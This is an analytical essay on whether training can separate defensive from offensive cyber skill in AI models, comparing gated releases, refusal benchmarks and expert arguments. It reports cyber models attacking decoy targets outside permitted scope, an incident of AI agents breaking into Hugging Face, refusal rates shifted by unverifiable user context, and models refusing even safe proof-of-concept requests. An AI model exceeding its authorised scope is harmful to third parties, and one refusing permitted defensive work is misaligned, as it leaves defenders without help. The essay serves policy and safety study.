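This arrangement lets Anthropic loosen a filter that blocks too much without retraining the model. Approved security professionals get all of the model's skill, but so do attackers who find a way past the filter.

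Claude Opus 5's filters let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block looking for them in compiled binaries, along with penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect. Someone attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled program.

The rule treats the form of the code as a clue to who is asking. It doesn't separate defensive from offensive skill, since a missing length check is the same mistake in source code and in a binary. Working on a binary also takes reverse engineering, or reconstructing what a compiled program does, but that skill isn't specifically offensive either.

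Whether someone works from source code or binaries does not reliably show whether they are defending or attacking. Attackers can read the source code of Firefox, curl and PHP as easily as defenders can, and defenders have to study binaries when they analyse malware or check a product whose maker keeps the source private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, offered reverse engineering for such work. TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes analysts using it to hunt for malicious code in programs. OpenAI also restricted this model to the highest tier of its vetting scheme.

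Anthropic has also changed how it treats penetration testing. In 2025 it included basic penetration testing in the defensive tasks it trained Sonnet 4.5 to do, but by the time of Opus 5 it blocked the task by default. Models had become much better at penetration testing, which probably made requests from strangers look riskier, though the task itself was no more offensive than before.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

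OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers of users. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models with additional cyber training. In August 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red tier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company made this model by training GPT-5.6 Sol to be better at tasks such as finding zero-days and chaining exploits together, and to refuse less often.

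OpenAI measured refusals by giving the models requests for advanced work, including exploit chains and ways to bypass login checks or gain extra privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused. OpenAI says the test measures how often models respond to such requests, so the rise from 2% to 95% mainly reflects fewer refusals.

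Other tests are more informative about skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber began as GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing them shows a model before and after cyber training, although without a control. The results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, where more of the target's protections stay on, Sol did best within the standard 300 turns and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

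Training that included exploit development therefore improved one exploit score but not the other. This is further evidence that exploit practice does not carry over equally to all tasks, even in a strong model. OpenAI's announcement includes no patching test, so the effect on patching, the most clearly defensive skill, is unknown.

Access to either tier depends on identity checks, monitoring and legal commitments about how the customer will use the model. From September 2026, OpenAI also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

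### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. Selected Daybreak Red customers received it first, with the rest to follow.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that on a test of web penetration testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of what it was meant to find and Astra found 32%. The difference is about 0.4 in log-odds. On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, which implies that the test has about twenty. Astra refused every task, even with Daybreak Blue access, so its score of zero isn't evidence about its skill.

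OpenAI says the cyber model also beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If so, the two models differ in skill as well as in what they refuse. But these are OpenAI's own results, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification has been limited.

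GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also wrote working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the cyber training, because GPT-6 Cyber had a newer starting model.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at "High". Here too, the additional training may not explain the difference, because Astra had already reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

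GPT-6 Cyber has done defensive work too. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla began using some of the model's proposed patches. OpenAI also sent Linux kernel maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches. The Vanguard USA relays a report that OpenAI's internal tests showed gains in patch development, but gives no scores. Such gains would not be evidence of transfer anyway, because OpenAI had trained the model to help with fixes.

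OpenAI reports a much larger change in how often its cyber models attack the wrong target. It tested them on a version of ExploitGym with a decoy service outside the permitted scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. The odds of an out-of-scope action fell by a factor of about 80, while skill at exploitation rose. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never exploited the decoy.

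This is better evidence that training can separate skill from conduct than that it can separate offensive from defensive skill. Separating skill from conduct matters most for an agent that might go beyond an honest user's instructions. It offers much less protection against a malicious user, who can tell the model that the victim's server is in scope. The test may also resemble the training, which included a simulation of a break-in that OpenAI's models carried out during the summer.

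### Google's Flash Cyber models

Google gives vetted defenders access to its Flash Cyber models. The models reportedly build exploits to verify the flaws they find, so exploitation is part of the defensive product. This verification helps a maintainer with hundreds of suspected flaws decide which to fix first.

Building an exploit takes both skill and willingness, so the report does not show whether Google gave these models more exploit skill than its ordinary Flash models or only made them more willing to use the skill they already had.

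The releases compare as follows:

| Versions | Skill | Willingness | Filter or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Same model | Same model | Looser safeguards for Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without Daybreak Blue | Same model | Same model | Blue removes filters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Cyber better on some tests, worse on others | Cyber refuses far less | Cyber needs Red approval |
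| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Cyber better on most tasks, according to OpenAI | Cyber refuses less | Cyber needs Red approval |
| Google's Flash and Flash Cyber | Not established | Not established | Vetted access for Flash Cyber |

### Where models stop helping

CyberDualEval, the benchmark that Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, also measures where models and their filters stop helping. Each of its 430 tasks has three phases, which are analysis, proof of concept and exploit. In the analysis phase, the model receives source code and must find a flaw without a description of it. In the other two phases, it also receives the description. Each phase starts afresh, so a refusal in one does not prevent the model from attempting the next.

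Saebo and colleagues treat all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. They divide proofs of concept using the experts' ratings of how close each one is to an attack, counting the two lower levels as safe and the two higher levels as risky. This gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The dividing line is a matter of judgment, although pairs of experts put a proof of concept on the same side of it in 82.4% of comparisons.

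Five of the seven models with private weights refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The refused requests included all 157 safer proofs of concept, some of which only crash a program, so these models would not have helped a maintainer who wanted one to test a repair.

GPT-6 Astra came closest to the behaviour Saebo and colleagues wanted. It refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, but it did slightly worse than a rule that allows all analysis and blocks everything else.

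The two remaining private models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, helped with some proofs of concept but were poor at telling safe requests from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer requests and 13% of the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer proofs of concept (93%) than the riskier ones (76%). Its filter may have reacted more to mentions of memory corruption than to a simple web attack that needs almost no further work.

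Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests, or about half of the analysis tasks. The paper's other figures imply that it accepted nearly all of the 190 analysis tasks with checkable answers, but only about one in seven of the rest. The checkable tasks directed the model to particular files, while most of the others came with a running copy of the vulnerable server. The model's filter may have misclassified probing that server as penetration testing.

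None of these refusals shows an inability to do the work. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 78.1% of the requests that it accepted and the researchers could check, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. Nearly all the refusals from private models came from the provider's filters, but a log records only the layer that acted first, so the models might have refused even without the filters. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in this benchmark came from filters, yet in OpenAI's own test it kept refusing advanced requests after the company removed them.

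The results for the three open-weight models are more informative about skill because these models rarely refused. GLM-5.3 never refused, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five of the 1,290 phases, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. On the phases that the researchers could check, the models succeeded in 62% to 68% of safe requests and 59% to 64% of risky ones. This shows that they have substantial skill at both kinds of request. It doesn't show that exploitation is as easy as analysis, because the models had a description of the flaw only for the later phases.

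Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They also added four or five sentences of context to requests from 50 of the tasks, claiming, for example, that the user was doing a university assignment or an authorised penetration test. When the context described a university assignment, Opus 5.5 accepted 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. The model cannot check such claims, which is a reason for developers to verify users before accepting any requests from them.

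### What the use of permission implies

The developers do not seem confident enough in training to depend on it to separate defensive cyber skill from offensive skill. If they were, they could offer everyone a model that could repair software but not attack it, without checking who the users were. None of these releases does that. OpenAI added exploit training to the models it reserves for defenders. Anthropic had experimented with reducing cyber skill in Opus 4.7, but two months later it relied on safeguards to distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

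OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, and gave this as a reason for broad access. But it also said that this advantage might narrow as offensive skill improved. OpenAI was describing a model whose skills were uneven at the time, as Anthropic had with Opus 4.6, not a lasting separation between defensive and offensive skill created by training.

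Cost could partly explain why developers prefer to limit what a model is allowed to do rather than what it is able to do. One model with two sets of filters is cheaper than two models, and a developer can change the rules in a day. The developer can also apply different rules to different people. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company trained Astra so that it could make the model's refusals stricter for users it had flagged as high-risk. If training had removed a skill instead, it would be gone for everyone. Cost explains less about GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, since OpenAI paid to train separate versions.

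Demand better explains those models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how the security companies it works with do penetration testing and simulated attacks for their customers. They need a model that can attack. Many defenders had also complained about refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, leading models refused to help the company with parts of its response, and it switched to open-weight ones. Developers would therefore have reason to sell an attack-capable model to vetted users even if they knew how to train a purely defensive one.

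So these choices are only weak evidence that training can't separate defensive skill from offensive skill. They show that developers found it more practical to restrict what models are allowed to do, which might be true even if a careful experiment found that training a model to patch vulnerabilities did not make it any better at exploiting them.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on restricting what the model is allowed to do, because users can remove both filters and refusals. A lasting limit on offence would have to be a limit on the model's skill. Developers of open-weight models therefore have the most to gain from training models to be skilled at defence but not offence, but the results for GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash provide no evidence that they have done so.

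## Arguments that defensive and offensive skill are one skill, and the replies

Many security professionals think that finding, repairing and exploiting flaws all draw on one skill, so a model cannot be taught the defensive part alone. On their view, developers must control access to a cyber-capable model rather than change what it can do, and some developers already do this. People argue for the one-skill view in several ways, and not all of their arguments concern training. Some show only that attackers and defenders want the same skill, or that defenders would be worse off without an attacker's abilities.

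### Finding a flaw as the first step of an attack

Some people argue that getting better at finding flaws is the same as getting better at attacking, because an attacker who breaks in through software needs a flaw to use, and a model that is better at finding flaws will supply more of them. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China is trying to copy*, the capabilities used to find more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing could, in the wrong hands, "generate an equivalent number of exploits".

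That conclusion also assumes that a shortage of flaws is what holds attackers back, which is the point in dispute. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs an exploit as well as a flaw. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told WashU's news service that exploitation also takes access, time, resources, technical skill and sometimes luck.

Suppose an attack has three steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker finds a usable flaw in 40% of targets, turns a flaw into a working exploit 5% of the time, and gets the exploit to the target 50% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 1%, of cases. Now suppose a better model multiplies the odds of success at one step by six, a rise of 1.8 in log-odds:

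| Case | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Reach the target | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Better finding | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Better exploiting | 40% | 24% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Publicly known flaw | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Publicly known flaw, better exploiting | 100% | 24% | 50% | 12.0% |

Getting better at finding flaws doubles the attacker's success rate, but an equal gain in exploiting them multiplies it almost five times. Perfect finding could raise the rate to only 2.5%, while perfect exploiting could raise it to 20%. If the flaw is already public, skill at finding new ones does not help the attacker.

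In practice the steps are not independent. An attacker who finds many flaws can pick the easiest to exploit, so getting better at finding flaws also helps with the second step. The third step is harder to quantify because tests often leave it out. In AISI's simulated network attacks, for example, the testers give the model access to the network.

The evidence is mixed on whether real attackers are limited more by finding flaws or by exploiting them. Axios reports that most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies haven't patched, which suggests that attackers already have plenty of flaws to use. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities were rated "critical" in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use. Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's study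 of Mythos Preview, thinks the gap exists mainly because attackers lack the time to exploit the rest. The comparison is rough, since CISA can list a flaw only if somebody noticed an attack that used it, and the flaws it lists need not be critical. If Chauvin is right, attackers would gain much more from a model that writes exploits than from one that finds flaws.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the AI security engineer Joshua Saxe argues that attackers can already get into most networks they choose. He writes that whenever a company he worked for tested its own defences, the testers reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". He argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should by now have produced a surge in breaches, and he sees none.

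Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, by contrast, says expertise in vulnerability research and exploit development has historically been the bottleneck. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity": sophisticated attacks need rare skills and a lot of time, which limits how many targets attackers can pursue.

Saxe and Irregular could both be right, because a skilled team might be able to break into almost any single organisation but not have the time to break into thousands. The absence of a surge is also weak evidence about models as strong as Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations, so few attackers could have used it.

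Even if finding flaws were the main bottleneck, this argument would show only that finding them helps both attackers and defenders, not that training a model to patch software or detect intruders makes it a better attacker.

### Whether defenders need exploits to check their findings

Another argument is that a model that can't write exploits would be a worse defender. Models report more suspected flaws than people can examine, and some of the reports are wrong. The most convincing way to confirm and rank the flaws is to build an attack and see what it achieves. The argument assumes that ranking requires an exploit, which is doubtful because a proof of concept might be enough.

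As Anthropic notes, a proof of concept doesn't show that an attacker could do harm with the bug. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a case where this mattered. Cloudflare, which runs network services for millions of internet applications, used Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other models found many of the same bugs and explained why they were interesting, but did not work out whether anyone could combine them into an attack. Mythos Preview could turn several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit. Alone, each bug might have sat in a backlog for years, and showing that it caused a crash would not have raised its priority.

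Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, whose system found flaws in curl, makes the same case in general terms. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she argues that defenders can't set priorities properly without understanding how severe an attack would be and how it would work. Chauvin, who thinks exploit writing mostly helps attackers, makes an exception for its use in setting priorities. About 48,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2025, and many organisations have tens of thousands of unrepaired ones in their systems, so they need some way to decide which to deal with first.

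Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mozilla's engineers generally decide whether a bug is dangerous without building an exploit. If a tool reports a typical sign of memory corruption, such as a program using memory it has already released, they rate the bug high-severity and assume that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. A failed attempt to write an exploit could make a dangerous bug look harmless, and skipping the attempt leaves more time to find and fix other bugs. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

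Mozilla had handled the earlier reports from Opus 4.6 in much the same way. According to SC Media, these came with minimal test cases that let Mozilla's security team reproduce each problem quickly. Mozilla then invited Anthropic to send further reports in bulk without having its staff check them first.

Google's requirements for bug reports vary by product. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the company now prefers short reports on its Chrome browser, with little more than an input that reproduces the bug. It has also dropped the bonuses it introduced last year for showing that a Chrome bug allows remote code execution, though its payments for Chrome bugs still depend partly on how exploitable the bugs are. But for flaws in parts of the Linux kernel that Google doesn't maintain, it wants proof that someone could exploit them on Android or its own devices.

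Whether a crash is enough evidence for a defender seems to depend on how easily the defender can act on it. Mozilla owns its code and has the staff to fix almost everything it finds. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. A hospital with thousands of outdated programs can't do that, so it has more use for evidence of which flaws attackers could exploit. Some flaws, such as a missing permission check, also cause no crash, and the only way to demonstrate one may be to do what the program should have forbidden.

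Defenders can also get some of the benefits of an exploit without writing a complete one. In the stage of its process that Cloudflare considers most important, an agent checks whether outside input can reach a confirmed bug. The agent has to follow data through many programs, but it doesn't have to take control of any of them.

Mozilla uses another shortcut when it looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. It lets the model change the browser's code so that the process inside the sandbox behaves as if an attacker had already taken it over. The model can then test an escape without being able to take over the process, which a real attacker would have to do first.

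A model that is skilled at exploiting vulnerabilities can still misjudge their severity. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

The verification argument is sound for some defenders, but it describes what they would lose if a model had defensive skill without offensive skill. It therefore assumes that such a model is possible, and doesn't show that the two skills are inseparable. As with checking patches, a separate model under tighter control could test the few cases where an exploit would change the decision.

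### Reasoning about code, and what a delay is worth

The argument from general ability is the only one that directly denies that training can separate the skills. It runs as follows:

1. Patching and exploiting both depend on reasoning about code.
2. Developers will keep improving that reasoning, because customers want it.
3. Better reasoning sooner or later raises every skill that depends on it.
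4. Therefore no choice of training data can keep exploit skill low for long in a model that gets better at defence.

Baloo accepts something close to the first premise when she says that the capability behind exploit development also serves vulnerability research, repairs, incident response and reviewing new code. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise calls the cyber capabilities of general models "inherently dual-use". Few people dispute the second premise. The argument rests mainly on the third, because two skills can share a foundation and still depend on it to different degrees.

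The rapid change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview supports the claim that defensive and offensive skill are one skill. Opus 4.6 rarely completed an exploit. Anthropic says that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview for a way to take control of a program remotely and found a working exploit the next morning. If general improvements produced that change, a gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them can close within months.

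Other results suggest that defensive and offensive skill need not rise together. Extra reasoning did little for models that wrote detection rules, and a capable model needed hints from human experts to exploit some V8 flaws. So general ability may improve detection less than it improves patching or exploitation, or it may improve exploitation less once the remaining obstacles require specialist knowledge. Neither result shows how long a developer could maintain a gap between defensive and offensive skill.

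A temporary gap between defensive and offensive skill could still be useful. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but does not cure anyone. They are writing about restricted access, but a model that became good at patching before it became good at exploitation would create a similar buffer.

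A model that everyone could use to find and repair flaws, but that was poor at exploiting them, would also avoid one of the main drawbacks of restricting access. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they remain exposed. That is a good objection to withholding a whole model, but it applies much less to this one, because defenders would lose only the help with verification.

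How long such a buffer lasts would depend on the models that attackers can get elsewhere. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best private ones. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, puts the lag at "only a few months" and adds that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and then train it further for attacks. One company's restraint in training might therefore achieve little unless others also held back.

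Even eight months would be too short for some repairs, though long enough for many. Axios notes that IT teams often have to test an update before installing it, and that many updates require downtime. Some factory equipment and household devices never receive updates, so a delay will help only if their owners replace them or protect them in other ways.

Differences in cost offer less protection than they may seem to, because an attacker can use the same exploit against many machines running the same software. Anthropic estimates that a Windows exploit costs roughly $2,000. That would deter someone who wanted to attack a single home computer, but the cost per attack is small when the exploit is used against many.

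### The same skill in different hands

A person can accept that defence and offence use one skill and still think that AI will favour defenders. On this argument, defenders can do more with the skill because they have the source code, can search it for flaws before attackers see the finished product, and can remove the flaws they find. Zhang stresses that defenders have direct access to their own systems, while attackers usually work from outside and have to spend time and money getting past every barrier. Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power.

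Under this argument, the difference between defence and offence lies in what users can do with the model rather than in what the model can do. A developer who accepted this would have little reason to try to separate the skills in training. The premise that most needs support is that defenders can fix a flaw once it is found and get the fix to users before attackers exploit it.

Chauvin gives the most detailed case for the defender's advantage in discovery. He argues that until recently both sides searched only a small part of the world's software, because searching took so much skilled labour. They rarely found the same flaws, so attackers could use nearly everything they found. AI makes it possible to search most of the code, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

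A calculation shows how this might happen and why the early stages could be dangerous. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share *s* of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses, which number 1,000 × *s* × (1 − *s*).

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender missed |
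|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 188 |
| 95% | 950 | 48 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

As both sides improve, the attacker's supply of flaws first grows to five times its original size. It returns to its original size only when each side finds 95% of all flaws. Defenders can do better by searching harder than attackers or by searching before release. Chauvin also expects two people who search the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer.

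Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed, and that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. There are reasons to doubt this. Mozilla, which had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, said it had not yet found all the browser's hidden bugs. Chauvin also thinks severe flaws are mostly easy to spot, with exceptions such as errors that depend on the exact timing of events. The bugs Mozilla published include some timing errors, so models can find at least some of the difficult flaws, but nobody knows how many remain.

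Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it and users install the repair. Chauvin therefore expects a difficult period in 2026 and 2027, since attackers can also learn from every published patch where the old flaw was. Cloudflare reports that some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, although testing that the patch breaks nothing else can take a day. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Cloudflare runs much of its own software and can update it centrally, so it is better placed than most defenders.

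Chauvin reaches the opposite conclusion about exploit writing. He thinks it will "starkly favor attackers" for as long as they have good vulnerabilities to exploit, except when it is used to check and rank flaws. He worries even more about intrusions, in which an agent works its way through a live network. Many small organisations have weak defences and have been safe mainly because attackers had more profitable uses for their time. Cheap agents would remove that protection, and repairing software flaws would not restore it. He thinks such intrusions could increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

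If Chauvin is right, the position argument holds for discovery but fails for exploitation and intrusion. Separating those skills in training would then be well worth trying, though his argument gives no reason to think it would work.

Other assessments are less favourable to defenders in the short run. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, starts from the observation that attackers have historically had large structural advantages in cyberspace. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) surveyed experts on which side AI would help more and gives attackers an expected advantage of 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. The experts answered before the current models existed, but like Chauvin they expected the attackers' lead to shrink with time.

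### Restricting access or directing it

Saxe and Baloo both conclude that, because the skills overlap, developers should not heavily restrict cyber-capable models. Saxe thinks defenders have the most to gain because they are already losing. Skilled attackers can break into systems without AI, whereas defenders could use it to fix problems neglected for years, such as missing login protections and outdated software. He expects serious attackers to avoid private models, whose developers can watch and block them, so he favours wide access with monitoring. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, though he accepts that this would help some attackers.

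In support, Saxe points to earlier security tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. They raised similar fears, and in his view the benefits to defenders outweighed the harm each time. But a model that can plan and carry out an attack requires much less human skill than those tools did. Saxe says he would support locking a model down if the evidence changed. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview with him after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, covers why AI has so far favoured defenders and how states could train open-weight models into weapons.

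Baloo says the best case for restriction is that a capable model puts years of expertise within reach of people who lack it. She accepts that restrictions can make attacks harder, slow the spread of new techniques and gain time, though they won't stop the most determined states. But she objects that they do more harm to defenders, who are short of staff, time and money. Large companies can use people to make up for a missing tool, while small companies and public bodies often can't. She compares the restrictions to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Baloo has a commercial interest in the question as an executive at a company that sells AI security work, but the difference between large and small defenders doesn't depend on that interest.

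In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a middle course called differential access. Developers would promote wide use of lower-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. The institute recommends basing access on a model's highest rating in any area of cyber skill. Training a model to have low exploit skill would therefore widen access to it only if none of its other skills had reached a dangerous level.

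Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on that proposal, argued in June 2026 that hospitals, ports and water companies need more than access. They also need tools that fit their systems and staff who can run them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggested that governments pay for the tools and staff, starting with the services whose failure would do the most harm.

Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that developers may be able to deliberately shape which tasks models are better at, by training them on data for work that favours defence. Their examples include patching, keeping track of an organisation's machines, checking how those machines are configured, connecting related alerts and responding to incidents. They offer no evidence that offensive skill would stay the same, but their aim is to widen the gap between defenders and attackers. Such training could achieve that even if it also made models somewhat better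 at writing exploits, provided defenders gained more.
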